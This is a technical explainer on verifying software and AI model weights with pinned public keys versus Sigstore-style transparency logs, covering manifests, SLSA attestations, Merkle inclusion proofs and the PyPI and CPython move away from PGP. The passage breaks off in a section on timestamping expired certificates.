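# Transparency logs and pinned public keys for verifying software and AI model artefacts

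## What checking a signature proves, and what the checker must already trust

Code signing means attaching a digital signature to software so that a recipient can check the software before running it. Linux distributions have signed their packages for decades (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). Language registries, the public servers from which programmers download packages (npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python), adopted signing later and less consistently. Some developers of machine-learning models now sign their weights in much the same way. The term *artefact* covers any file or set of files that someone releases and someone else checks, including packages and model weights.

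A recipient can check a signed artefact in two ways. The first is to use a *pinned key*, which is the developer's public key obtained in advance, and accept any artefact whose signature verifies against it. The second also requires proof that the signature is recorded in a *transparency log*. An operator can add entries to this public record, but nobody can alter or remove one without detection. Both methods use the same signature mathematics, but they differ in what the recipient must already trust and in how much someone who steals signing credentials can do undetected.

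### From bytes to a signature

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, the *digest*. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. The digest of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins 185f8db3, and you can't tell from the two digests that the inputs were so similar. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so two people can in practice check that they have the same file by comparing digests. But anyone can compute a digest, because doing so requires no secret, so an attacker who replaces a file on a server can also replace the digest printed beside it.

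The developer generates a private key *sk*, which the developer keeps secret, and a matching public key *pk*, which anyone may have. Signing a message *m* computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). The algorithm works on a digest of *m*, so a signature on a hundred gigabytes is no larger than a signature on a sentence. Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) then returns accept or reject. The security claim is that nobody without *sk* can feasibly produce an *s* that Verify accepts for a message the developer never signed.

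Take a developer who releases a model of three files: the weights, the tokenizer (the rules that turn text into the numbers a model takes as input) and the configuration. Operators will load it on a cluster with no connection to the internet. The developer could sign each file separately, but then an attacker could pair the current weights with last year's tokenizer and every signature would still verify. So the developer writes a *manifest*, a list of the files with the digest of each, and signs the list as one unit. GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, the code-hosting company's guide to signing builds, recommends signing manifests of this sort and advises against signing individual source files, and the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signed models rests on the same idea. With digests invented and shortened for the example, the manifest reads:

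```
example-model 1.0
weights.safetensors   sha256   9c41...e07b
tokenizer.json        sha256   51fa...2d90
config.json           sha256   e8b3...76c4
```

The operators copy five files to the cluster: the three above, the manifest and its signature. The verifying program there already has the developer's public key. It runs Verify on the manifest first, because the manifest's origin is unknown until that succeeds. Then it computes the digest of each model file, compares it with the value listed in the manifest, and refuses the set if any file is missing or extra.

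Now suppose someone changes one byte of the weights during the transfer. The signature on the manifest still verifies, since nobody touched the manifest. But the weights now hash to, say, 03d7...b15a where the manifest lists 9c41...e07b, so the program does not load them. A more careful attacker also edits the manifest to list 03d7...b15a. All three files then match the list, but the signature fails because the developer signed a different list. The attacker can sign the edited manifest with their own key, but that signature verifies only against the attacker's public key, not the developer's. To pass the check, the attacker must either steal the developer's private key or replace the public key that the cluster holds. The whole check depends on that public key, but gives no evidence that it is the right one.

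### Trust anchors, certificates and identity tokens

A public key that the verifier accepts without further proof is a *trust anchor*. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) defines a trust anchor as an authoritative entity represented by a public key and associated data. The associated data limit the kinds of information on which that entity is authoritative. For example, the cluster should accept the developer's key for this model but reject it for an operating system update.

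Keeping a key for every developer is laborious when there are thousands of them, and certificates reduce the number of keys a verifier must keep. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given name. A verifier that holds the authority's key as its trust anchor can check signatures by people whose keys it didn't already have, which is how browsers check websites.

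The certificate authority must identify who is requesting a certificate. OpenID Connect (OIDC) is a standard that lets a login provider confirm an identity to another service. The provider issues an *OIDC token*, a short-lived signed message stating that its bearer is a certain user or, on a build service, a certain *workflow* (a scripted job) in a certain repository. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes how a workflow exchanges a token for a certificate. The workflow gets a token from its provider and sends it, with the public half of a new key pair, to Fulcio, the certificate authority of the open-source signing project Sigstore. Fulcio checks that the token has not expired and that the claimed provider issued it, then returns a certificate that binds the identity to the key. This is called keyless signing because the workflow can sign once and then discard the private key.

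A verifier gains a readable name. PyPI's *Attestation internals* contrasts "Alice signed for foo" with a statement that some numbered key signed for it. In exchange, the verifier must trust a third party to link the key to the identity, a tradeoff PyPI likens to the one HTTPS users accept. The cluster would also need a rule about names, such as accepting only certificates issued to the release workflow in the developer's own repository. Without such a rule, an attacker could log in under their own account, receive a genuine certificate and pass the check.

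### Four separate questions

People want to know four things about a signed file: whether its bytes are unchanged, who signed it, how it was made, and whether it is safe. A valid signature on a manifest proves *integrity*, meaning that the bytes received are the ones the key holder signed.

A bare digest gives a weaker result. Package managers write a *lockfile*, which records the exact version and digest of every dependency when a programmer locks the set. If a later install produces the same digests, the bytes have not changed since then. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that this does not show they were ever the right bytes. If an attacker had already swapped a package, the lockfile records the digest of the swapped version and every later check passes. Similarly, an operator who downloads the model on Monday, notes its digest and compares it on the cluster on Friday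 learns that the file was transferred intact, but not whether it was the right file on Monday. One remedy is to record signing data as well as the digest. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that a newer Python lockfile does this so that a later release without signing data would stand out.

According to PyPI, a valid signature proves that someone had access to the signing identity while the package was being built, but not whether that person was the owner or a thief. How much a signature proves also depends on what the signer knew. Debian and Fedora build packages on their own machines, so their signatures show that the distribution built the package from source that a vetted packager uploaded. A language registry accepts files that authors built anywhere, and its signature shows only that the download matches the upload. Nesbitt observes that a release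 an attacker uploads with a stolen token receives the same registry signature as a real one.

### Attestations: how an artefact came to be

*Provenance* is where an artefact came from: its source, its builder and the steps between. The bytes of a weights file do not reveal this, so somebody has to state it and sign the statement. A signed statement about an artefact is called an *attestation*. Many registries use the layout of in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a software pipeline. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement with a `_type` that fixes the version of the format, a `subject` that lists artefacts by digest, a `predicateType` that identifies the kind of claim, and a `predicate` that contains the claim.

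For builds, the usual predicate comes from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification that grades how well a build resists tampering. If a hosted build service had packaged the three-file model, the main fields would look like this:

| Field | What it records | Entry for the three-file model |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The outputs, with digests | weights.safetensors, 9c41...e07b, and the two other files |
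| `buildType` | The template for reading the remaining fields | A GitHub Actions workflow |
| `externalParameters` | Inputs that someone outside the build platform can set | Repository example-lab/example-model, branch main, workflow release.yml |
| `resolvedDependencies` | What the build fetched, with digests | Source commit 4be2...19d0 |
| `builder.id` | The platform that ran the build and wrote the record | A GitHub-hosted machine |

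The branch and the commit have separate fields because a branch name points to different code from week to week, while a commit digest identifies the exact source. GitLab's *SLSA provenance specification* includes a real statement with the same structure, which lists the SHA-256 digest of a file called artifacts.zip, the source repository and the job that produced the file.

In-toto matches subjects purely by digest, so a renamed file still matches its attestation. If an attacker swaps the names of the tokenizer and the configuration, every digest also still matches some subject, so a verifier must compare names as well when it matters which file is which. Two sets of digests match if their values agree for any one algorithm, so the producer and consumer must agree beforehand which algorithms to accept.

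Whoever starts a build can choose its `externalParameters`, so SLSA treats them as untrusted and requires verifiers to check them. It treats the builder as trusted. `builder.id` stands for all the software, hardware and people that must run the build faithfully and record it truthfully, and no field in the statement can show that they did. The list of dependencies may also be incomplete, even at Build Level 3, the highest level of the build track.

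SLSA's *Build*, the specification's guidance on verification, sets out a procedure for this. The verifier checks the signature against its configured roots of trust, matches the subject to the artefact's digest, confirms the `predicateType`, and looks up how far it trusts that builder with that signing key. It then compares the builder, the source repository, the `buildType` and the external parameters with the values it expects. This comparison is essential because an attacker can copy the developer's repository, add a backdoor and run the copy through the same build service. The service will then sign a truthful statement in which only the repository name differs from what the verifier expects.

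The verifier must also trust some source for the expected values. It can take them from the first release without checking them and raise an alarm when a later release differs. PyPI's example is a project whose releases always came from pypa/sampleproject until one arrives from pypa/evil-sampleproject. This method protects only users who started before the attack. Alternatively, the producer can publish the values over an authenticated channel, or the package name can contain them, as in Go, where the name is the location of the source.

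Some attestations don't describe a build, so a checker needs to know an attestation's predicate as well as that it exists. A *publish attestation* records who uploaded a file, and deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* distinguishes it from SLSA provenance, which links the package to its source and build system. PyPI's standard upload tool produces only publish attestations by default. Nesbitt found that a recent release of pip, Python's package installer, had a single publish attestation and no build provenance. npm packages with provenance have both.

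### Why no signature shows that an artefact is safe

The organisations that run these systems agree that provenance does not prove software is safe. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance does not guarantee the absence of malicious code, but gives developers a link to source and build instructions they can audit. GitHub gives the same warning and adds that attestations provide no security benefit unless someone verifies them. SLSA excludes from its scope both code quality and producers who intentionally write malware. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) concluded that "a signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one" after examining malicious npm packages from May 2026 whose attestations were cryptographically valid.

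Verify only checks whether the signature on a string of bytes matches a key, so a backdoored model signed with the developer's key passes just as a sound one does. If the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, every check on the cluster still succeeds. A signature can still help operators rely on a safety judgement made elsewhere. When a laboratory has tested the model whose weights hash to 9c41...e07b, matching digests assure the operators that they are loading that same model, but the judgement that it is safe comes from the laboratory's tests.

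### Two meanings of "offline"

Engineers use "offline" in two unrelated senses, one of which describes a private key that its owner stores off the network. In The Update Framework, a design for securing software repositories, the root keys are stored offline in hardware and taken out about once a year, as Nesbitt describes. By contrast, if a single signing key is kept online for automatic releases, anyone who breaks into the release server can sign anything.

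"Offline" can also describe verification that makes no network call. The disconnected cluster needs this kind of verification, wherever the developer keeps the private key. The cluster can verify offline even if the developer signs with a key on a networked build server. Another developer may lock the key in a safe while customers run a verifier that queries an online service at every install.

A verifier with the log's public key can check locally that an entry is in the log, though confusing the two senses leads to the belief that this needs a live connection. The log is a Merkle tree, which combines digests pairwise up to a single root, and the proof that it contains an entry is a short list of digests that fits in a file beside the signature. The slides in KTH's *GitHub update* list downloading an attestation for offline verification among the ordinary ways to use one. The developer must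 be able to reach the log when signing and recording the entry, but the cluster never needs to contact it.

### The disagreement

SLSA's sample verifier configuration lists builders with pinned public keys beside one that authenticates through Sigstore, so the formats accommodate either method, and the dispute is over which one a careful recipient should require. With a pinned key, the cluster depends on one developer's key, and there is no certificate authority or log operator whose failure could let an impostor in. GitHub objected in *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) that a maintainer's key can be stolen and gives no verifiable link from source code to package, and Trail of Bits chose identity-based signing for PyPI to avoid managing keys (*Attestations*, 2024). GitHub's objection about the missing link is weaker than it looks, since a pinned key can sign a provenance statement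 as easily as a manifest. Theft is the harder problem, because someone who steals the developer's private key can sign one malicious manifest and deliver it to one cluster without anyone else seeing it. Requiring a log entry would force the thief to leave public evidence. The two sides disagree over whether that evidence justifies trusting additional keys and services when the cluster cannot consult the log itself and perhaps nobody outside is reading it.

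## The case for checking against a public key held in advance

A developer who relies on a pinned key generates a key pair once, gets the public key to the operators of the disconnected cluster, and signs a manifest for each release. The operators check the manifest with a program that needs only the public key, the manifest and the signature. No outside company or service has to take part. Defenders of the method value this independence above all, and most objections concern the work it leaves to the developer and the operators.

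### Four steps from key pair to checked files

The developer first generates the key pair somewhere an attacker will struggle to reach. One option is a hardware token, a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that creates the private key internally and has no command to export it. The computer sends the token a digest, and the token returns a signature. Many tokens require a touch before each signature, so a person must be present. The developer can also use a computer that never joins a network, carrying the manifest in and the signature out on a memory stick. The developer doesn't need to copy the weights across, only the manifest, which is a few hundred bytes long. PHP Boy Scout's *cosign or GPG for a small project?* (2026) describes a third option, keeping the key in Amazon's key-management service. Nobody can copy the key to a laptop, but the developer can't sign unless the service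 responds.

The developer shares the public key through several channels, such as a website, a signed contract and a telephone call. The operators compare copies from at least two channels before installing the key on the cluster.

The other two steps, signing and verifying, recur with every release. With minisign, a small program for signing files, the commands are:

```
minisign -G                                        # once: make the key pair
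minisign -Sm manifest.txt -t 'example-model 1.0'   # developer, each release
minisign -Vm manifest.txt -p example-lab.pub       # cluster, each release
```

If the last command succeeds, the cluster compares the digest of each model file with the manifest. Signify, a similar program that Ted Unangst wrote for the OpenBSD operating system, has a documented option that verifies a signed list of digests and then checks the release files against it. The option checks only files on the list, so operators who want to refuse extra files must look for them separately.

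### What the files contain

*signify*, a post on Unangst's blog flak, describes the format of signify's public key files. Each file has a comment line, which the program ignores, and a line of data in base64, an encoding that writes three bytes as four printable characters. The data take up 42 bytes, or 56 characters: two bytes naming the algorithm (Ed25519, the only one signify supports), eight random bytes that serve as a key number, and the 32-byte key. The key number helps a user tell a wrong key from damaged data. Unangst left out the owner's name because an attacker could label a key "OpenBSD official" as easily as OpenBSD could.

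Minisign adds a *trusted comment*, a line of text that nobody can alter without the private key. The developer's program computes two signatures:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, BLAKE2b-512(manifest))
*g* = Sign(*sk*, *s* ‖ comment)

BLAKE2b-512 is a hash function, and ‖ means one string follows the other. The verifier hashes the manifest, checks *s*, then checks *g*. Because *g* covers *s*, an attacker can't move the comment from one release to another. The sample in docs.rs' *minisign verify* shows how a key and its signature match. The public key begins RWQf6LRCGA9i5 and the signature begins RUQf6LRCGA9i5. The first two bytes are "Ed" in the key and "ED" in the signature, where the capital D means the signer hashed the file first. The next eight bytes are the key number, which is the same in both.

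Developers who already log in to servers with SSH keys can also use them to sign files. The draft standard *Lightweight Secure Shell (SSH) Signature Format* (Kinne, Miller and Josefsson, 2026) gives each signature a *namespace*, a label for its purpose. If the cluster accepts only the namespace "model-release", an attacker can't reuse a signature that the developer made for another purpose. The signature file also includes a copy of the signer's public key. If a verifier relied on that copy, it would accept a file that an attacker had signed with their own key. The draft recommends using the locally configured key and treating the enclosed one as untrusted input.

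OpenPGP is a standard that grew out of the 1990s encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Its best-known implementation is GnuPG, or GPG. An OpenPGP key file can contain a primary key, subkeys for particular tasks, names, expiry dates and other people's signatures on the key. The verifier must use all this to work out whether the signing key is valid before trusting a signature made with it.

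Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, can also use a developer's own key. Sigstore's *Signing with Self-Managed Keys* gives a command that writes a password-protected private key and a public key to two files, or creates them in a key-management service. Signing produces a *bundle*, one file with the signature and whatever else the verifier needs. According to Sigstore's *Signing Blobs*, a bundle includes proof of an entry in a public log, so a developer who wants a purely private check has to configure Cosign to leave the log out.

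| Format | Public key file | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| signify | Algorithm, key number, key | The manifest |
| minisign | Algorithm, key number, key | A digest of the manifest; a second signature covers the first one and the trusted comment |
| SSH | Key type and key | A fixed prefix, the namespace, the name of the hash function and a digest of the manifest |
| OpenPGP | Primary key, subkeys, names, expiry dates, signatures on the key | The manifest and details such as the signing time |
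| Cosign with own key | Key alone | A digest of the manifest, with the default type of key |

None of these formats stops an attacker from delivering last year's manifest with last year's files, all validly signed. Unangst conceded in flak's *signify shortcomings* that someone could roll an OpenBSD release back to a beta version, and OpenBSD later added a file with a build timestamp. The cluster can guard against rollback by recording the highest version it has installed and refusing anything lower, provided the manifest or the trusted comment includes the version. An attacker who withholds a new release is harder to detect. Unangst called that problem hard to solve completely for a system that should work offline.

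### Fewer parts and fewer parties

Operators must also trust the verifying program, so its size matters. Unangst wanted a tool that would fit on OpenBSD's installation floppy, which held 1.47 megabytes; the compressed GnuPG package alone took 2.7. The minisign library on docs.rs depends on no other package. When Python's developers proposed moving to Sigstore, Fedora's Python maintainer objected that the Python version of Sigstore's verifier had too many dependencies (Brockmeier, 2024, *Python PGP proposal poses packaging puzzles*).

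This argument works for signify and minisign but not for OpenPGP. In December 2025 two researchers presented 14 flaws in signing and encryption tools. Walfield (2026), who develops a rival OpenPGP program, writes in *Thoughts on To Sign or Not to Sign* that they ranged from buffer overflows to poor input checking. Brockmeier (2026), in *Responses to gpg.fail*, counted 11 in GnuPG and two in minisign. Both minisign flaws let an attacker insert text into the trusted comment, so operators who use that comment to enforce version numbers should run a corrected release. GnuPG's maintainer accepted only one of the GnuPG findings as serious. But in the mailing-list debate that followed, Peter Gutmann said he was worried that two people could quickly find so many bugs in the program that authenticates most software outside Windows. He thought a tool for checking downloads should do only that.

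With a pinned key, the cluster also has to trust several fewer organisations. Larson (2024) acknowledged in *PEP 761*, the proposal to stop signing Python releases with PGP, that Sigstore depends more on central infrastructure: a certificate authority, a log and login providers such as Google and GitHub. A commenter on Brockmeier's 2024 article argued that if a project logs in to Sigstore with the same GitHub account that can change its code, the signature adds nothing except another point of failure. The signature does leave public evidence, but it doesn't stop an attacker who steals that account from both altering the release and signing it. If the key is on a token in the developer's desk, the same attacker can upload a malicious model but can't produce a signature that the cluster accepts. Developers lose most of this benefit if they let an automated release job use the key, since whoever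 controls the job can then request signatures.

Signing privately also avoids disclosing the signer's details. The Cosign instructions distributed by Debian warn that keyless signing may attach personal information, such as an email address, to the signed artefact. A laboratory preparing an unreleased model might not want even the time of signing in a permanent public record.

Defenders of pinned keys add that the developer's public key will still verify the manifest in twenty years, even if every company involved has closed. This advantage over Sigstore is smaller than many people assume, because checking a Sigstore bundle needs no online log lookup either, as a Sigstore maintainer explained in the *Pre-PEP discussion* on Python's forum. The clearer difference is in signing, because a developer with their own key can sign the next release even if Sigstore is down or has closed.

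Keys also expire, and algorithms can become insecure. Gutmann had struggled to find unexpired OpenPGP keys for verifying Linux packages, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break Ed25519. Josefsson (2025), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, recommended pairing Ed25519 with SLH-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to resist quantum attacks, but said that no practical tool yet offered the combination.

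### Theft, and requiring several keys

If a thief signed a manifest with a stolen key and sent it only to the cluster, pinning alone would not alert the developer. A hardware token prevents the thief from copying the key, so they must steal the device or take over the computer it is plugged into. Malicious software on that computer can send the token the digest of a different manifest while the developer believes they are signing their own, and most tokens have no screen to show what they are signing. If the token requires a touch, the attacker gets at most one signature per touch, and the developer may notice having to touch it twice. However, the operators can't tell from an ordinary Ed25519 signature whether the developer used a token.

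The developer can reduce the damage from a single theft by requiring signatures from several keys. In *threshold signing*, the verifier accepts a release only if at least *k* of *n* key holders have signed it. A thief therefore needs *k* keys, and the developer can still release after losing up to *n* − *k*. For example, three members of the developer's staff might each have a token, with the cluster pinning all three public keys and requiring valid signatures from two. A thief would then need two keys, and the developer could lose one and still release.

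If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief obtains at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The real improvement is smaller when the thefts aren't independent, for example because all three people keep their tokens in the same office. The extra signatures also don't help if all three people sign a manifest from one compromised build machine without checking how the files were made.

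The verifier must count distinct keys, or a thief could submit two signatures from the same key. Signify and minisign check one signature at a time, so the operators would need a short script to count the keys. The Update Framework's format includes the count. Some cryptographic schemes instead split one private key into shares, and any *k* holders can jointly compute a single ordinary signature. The cluster then pins one public key and needs no new software, but its operators can't see who approved the release.

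### Where the first copy comes from

Each OpenBSD release includes the public key for the next one, so a user with a genuine installation can keep upgrading securely. A new user has to get the first key some other way, which Unangst called "the hard part" on flak. His answer was to put copies in so many places that an attacker could hardly replace them all. According to Unangst, quoted in isopenbsdsecu.re's *Signify*, OpenBSD printed the key on its CDs and posted it on its website and on Twitter, and a person could read it aloud over the phone in under a minute. FreeBSD, a separate operating system, includes OpenBSD's keys in its own signify package, which gives users a way to get them that OpenBSD doesn't control.

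Copies of the key protect only people who compare them, and only when the copies reach them by independent routes. If the developer manages the website, the code repository and the social media account from one laptop, an attacker who controls that laptop can change all three. isopenbsdsecu.re points out that people who can't meet the developers in person, and whose government controls their network, can't establish that their first key is genuine with signify alone.

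OpenPGP's developers have tried several ways to solve this. In the *web of trust*, people check each other's identity documents and sign each other's keys, so that others can follow a chain of signatures from a key they know to one they don't. Brockmeier reports that key-signing parties have become rarer, and that Linux kernel developers built their own system in 2019 after attacks on public *keyservers*, where people look up keys. A newer directory lists a key only after verifying that its owner controls the email address on it, which Barker (2023), in *Thoughts on PyPI, PGP and Sigstore*, considered a real improvement. Web Key Directory, still a draft standard, lets developers publish a key under their own internet domain, where a compromised code-hosting company can't replace it.

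The cluster's operators are better placed than most users to get the key in advance, because they deal with one developer, probably under a contract, and can collect it in person. Someone who installs two hundred packages from two hundred strangers can't do that, and PyPI's experience with PGP illustrates the problem.

### PyPI and CPython drop PGP

PyPI let maintainers upload PGP signatures with their packages for years, but stopped accepting them in May 2023. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) gives the audit behind the decision. Over three years, 1,069 keys had produced about 50,000 signatures. About 30% of the keys were not on any major public keyserver, and nearly half of the rest had expired or had no valid link to an identity. Users could meaningfully verify signatures with only the remaining 36%, or roughly 385 keys. Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, they would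 have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded.

These figures are strong evidence against letting authors upload signatures while leaving users to find the keys. They are weaker evidence against pinning, because the audit looked for keys on keyservers, and a user who had obtained a key from the project itself could have verified signatures that the audit counted as unusable. In the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a contributor from OpenStack, a large cloud-software project, blamed some of the low use on PyPI's repeated hints that it would remove the feature. OpenStack publishes its signatures on a separate site, and according to the thread, people who package its software for Linux distributions know to fetch them there.

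Such packagers are the best answer to the objection that users never check signatures. Debian installs its archive public keys with the operating system. Its package manager verifies a signed index, which is linked to each package through a series of digests, and by default refuses a repository that fails the check. Users don't have to find a key or run a command. But the archive signature covers only what the distribution built, so somebody must still check the source code it was built from. Fedora verified the PGP signatures on Python's source, while a Debian developer admitted during the 2024 debate that Debian had never set this up.

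That debate concerned CPython, the standard implementation of Python, whose releases had carried both PGP and Sigstore signatures since version 3.11. Larson proposed dropping PGP signatures starting with version 3.14. Python's release managers are mostly volunteers, and each had to protect a private key for seven years or more, whereas signing with Sigstore meant logging in and clicking a button. He also argued that distributions had little reason to adopt Sigstore while PGP signatures remained available. Gentoo's developers wrote support for Sigstore within days of the draft proposal, but Debian's and Fedora's tools still lacked it. Python's Steering Council approved the change in November 2024, and older versions will continue to get PGP signatures until support for those versions ends.

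Larson said in the forum discussion of *PEP 761* that he had deliberately not based his case on PGP's security. The decision therefore shows that managing a key was too much work for CPython, but not whether a pinned key protects users well. Another participant said that in a large project, administrators keep an encrypted master key, export a subkey that can only sign, replace the keys twice a year, and sign each new key with the old one. That participant doubted that CPython had enough administrators to do this, though a laboratory that runs its own cluster may well have enough.

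Simon Josefsson (2026), who edits the SSH draft, thought critics judged PGP unfairly. He wrote that PGP's trouble with key distribution may come from trying to solve the problem, while newer tools have "given up on solving it". This is true of signify and minisign, which leave users to obtain the first key themselves. Sigstore users no longer need each developer's key, but they still need the trusted root file, which lists the keys of Sigstore's own services, and the identity of the expected signer. CPython publishes its release managers' identities for this purpose. An email address is easier to recognise than 56 random characters, but a user who copies the wrong address from a tampered page will accept an attacker's signature.

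Josefsson does not conclude that a pinned key is enough. In his survey of signing tools, he credited the designers of Sigstore and Sigsum with realising that signatures without transparency are ineffective against practical attacks. Sigsum is a simpler log for developers with their own keys. He accepts the central log because outsiders can check its operator. He still signs his own releases with GnuPG, using an Ed25519 key on a hardware token, and is adding Sigsum with a second key on the same device.

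## The case for requiring an entry in a public log

Supporters of transparency logs want the cluster to reject any signature without proof of a public log entry. Someone who steals the developer's private key then has to publish the malicious signature to get it accepted, and the developer can find it in the log.

The idea comes from the web. A certificate authority can issue a website's certificate to somebody who doesn't own the site, either by mistake or under attack, and browsers will then trust the impostor. Certificate Transparency publishes certificates so that website owners can look for ones they never requested. *Transparent Logging*, a guide to Google's open-source log software Trillian, calls it the original application of a transparent log. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *RFC 9162*, the specification of Certificate Transparency's second version, that a log can't stop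 an authority from issuing a wrong certificate but lets the people affected detect it. They intended browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that is not in a log. Sigstore applies the same rule to software signatures.

### A tree with eight entries

Because a Merkle tree combines digests in pairs up to a single root, the cluster can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the rest. SHA-256 digests are too long to work through by hand, so take a toy hash function with two-digit outputs. It combines a left digest *l* and a right digest *r* by computing 7*l* + 3*r* + 1 and keeping the last two digits. Suppose the log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and entry 5 records the signature on the developer's manifest. With invented digests for the entries, the tree is:

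```
root                          16
                  30                      35
            20          63          94          92
digest   12    45    83    27    60    91    31    58
entry     0     1     2     3     4     5     6     7
```

Entries 4 and 5 have the digests 60 and 91. The digest above them is 94, because 7 × 60 + 3 × 91 + 1 = 694. The root is 16, because 7 × 30 + 3 × 35 + 1 = 316.

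To prove that entry 5 is in the tree, the log supplies three digests: 60, 92 and 30. These are the neighbours that the cluster needs on the way up. The cluster hashes the entry itself to get 91, then computes:

7 × 60 + 3 × 91 + 1 = 694, which gives 94
7 × 94 + 3 × 92 + 1 = 935, which gives 35
7 × 30 + 3 × 35 + 1 = 316, which gives 16

The result matches the root, so the *inclusion proof* is valid. The entry's number, written in binary, determines which side each neighbour goes on. Entry 5 is 101, and reading from the right, a 1 puts the neighbour on the left and a 0 puts it on the right.

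If an attacker substitutes an entry with the digest 47, the same three steps give 62, 11 and 44, and the cluster rejects it. Anyone could defeat the toy function by solving for other numbers that lead to 16, but nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256. Real logs also hash entries and pairs differently. In the definition that Laurie and colleagues give, where ‖ joins two strings:

digest of an entry = HASH(0x00 ‖ entry)
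digest of a pair = HASH(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The different first bytes prevent an attacker from passing off a pair of inner digests as an entry.

A proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* digests, rounded up. Two billion entries need 31, because 2³¹ is about 2.15 billion. At 32 bytes each, that comes to 992 bytes, and doubling the size of the log adds only 32 bytes more.

### Checkpoints and consistency proofs

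An inclusion proof is useful only if the cluster has the right root. The log's operator therefore signs a *checkpoint*, which states the log's size and root at one moment. A sample in conference slides published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research lists the log's name, size (109,482 entries) and root on separate lines, followed by signatures. The cluster checks the operator's signature with the log's public key, which it must have obtained in advance.

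The operator could try to delete an embarrassing entry and sign a new root. Anyone who kept an earlier checkpoint can detect this by asking for a *consistency proof*, which shows that the newer log contains every entry in the older one, in the same order.

Suppose the earlier checkpoint covered entries 0 to 5. Its root was 93, because 7 × 30 + 3 × 94 + 1 = 493. The consistency proof consists of the digests 30, 94 and 92. The checker combines 30 and 94 to get the old root, 93. It then combines 94 and 92 to get 35, and 30 and 35 to get the new root, 16. The digests 30 and 94 cover the first six entries and appear in both calculations, so those entries haven't changed. If the operator had altered entry 2, the digest 30 would be different, and with a secure hash function they could not find a proof that gives both roots. For two billion entries, a consistency proof contains at most 32 digests.

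These proofs don't stop an operator from showing different people different versions of the log, which is called a *split view*. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users must treat a log as a trusted third party unless another mechanism, such as independent witnesses, exposes the inconsistency.

### Signing with a key that lasts minutes

Sigstore combines logging with keyless signing. Sigstore's *Spec* for client programs sets out the procedure. If the developer's release workflow runs on GitHub, it signs the manifest as follows:

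1. The workflow generates a key pair and exchanges its GitHub token for a Fulcio certificate, which expires after ten minutes, according to Sigstore's blog. Fulcio also submits the certificate to a Certificate Transparency log and returns it with the log's signed receipt.
2. The workflow signs the manifest with the private key. It can also send a digest of the signature to a timestamp authority, which signs the digest together with the current time.
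3. It uploads the manifest's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures. Rekor checks the signature and adds the entry.
4. The workflow destroys the private key and saves the certificate, signature, timestamp and log entry in a bundle.

The certificate log and Rekor expose different misconduct. If an attacker tricks Fulcio into issuing a certificate in the developer's name, the certificate log contains a certificate the developer never requested. If the attacker then uses that certificate to sign a manifest, the signature appears in Rekor even though the developer didn't make it.

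With Cosign, signing and verifying take one command each:

```
# developer
cosign sign-blob --bundle manifest.sigstore.json manifest.txt

# cluster
cosign verify-blob --bundle manifest.sigstore.json \
    --trusted-root trusted_root.json \
    --certificate-identity "$WORKFLOW" \
    --certificate-oidc-issuer "$ISSUER" manifest.txt
```

### Every check the verifier makes

The second command does much more than minisign's single signature check. The specification and Sigstore's *Policies*, which documents the Python client, describe the following checks:

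1. Establish a trusted time for the signature, from a timestamp authority or from Rekor. If there is none, verification fails.
2. Follow the certificate chain to Fulcio's root certificate, and confirm that every certificate in it was valid at that time. If there are two sources of time, do this for each.
3. Check the certificate log's signature on its receipt.
4. Compare the identity in the certificate, and the issuer of the token behind it, with the expected values.
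5. Compute the root from Rekor's inclusion proof, compare it with the checkpoint, and verify Rekor's signature on the checkpoint.
6. Confirm that the log entry contains the same signature, certificate and digest as the bundle and the manifest. Otherwise an attacker could attach a valid proof for an unrelated entry.
7. If Rekor supplied an insertion time, confirm that it falls within the certificate's ten minutes.
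8. Verify the signature on the manifest with the public key in the certificate.

The cluster then compares the model files with the manifest, just as it would with a pinned key.

The receipt in check 3 is only a promise to include the certificate in the log. Rekor v1 also issues such promises, and the specification lets an offline verifier accept one in place of an inclusion proof. A promise is weaker evidence because the log's operator could break it, although anyone holding the promise can later demand the proof and show that the operator failed to provide it. The Python client checks the inclusion proof and, if the bundle contains one, the promise.

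According to its Debian manual page, another Sigstore verifier requires both log entries and a timestamp by default, but an operator can turn these requirements off. The specification also allows signers to skip Rekor. The case for logging depends on the verifier rejecting signatures that lack a log entry, because a thief will not voluntarily log a malicious manifest.

The operators must choose the expected values in check 4 themselves. Sigstore's guide for end users tells them to decide which Sigstore instance, identity provider and identity they expect. The instance matters because anyone can run their own copy of Fulcio and issue certificates in any name. The guide's example verifies a Java library called ristretto by accepting any identity that begins with the address of the project's GitHub repository. This is convenient, but it accepts a certificate issued to any workflow in that repository,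 including one that an attacker has just added. The cluster's operators would do better to specify the release workflow and the main branch exactly.

### Proving the time of an expired certificate

Suppose the workflow gets a certificate at 14:00 on a Tuesday that expires at 14:10, and signs the manifest at 14:02. When the cluster verifies the manifest in March, the certificate has long expired, so the cluster has to establish that the signature existed before then. It can't accept the signer's word, since a thief who recovered the discarded key months later would also claim to have signed at 14:02.

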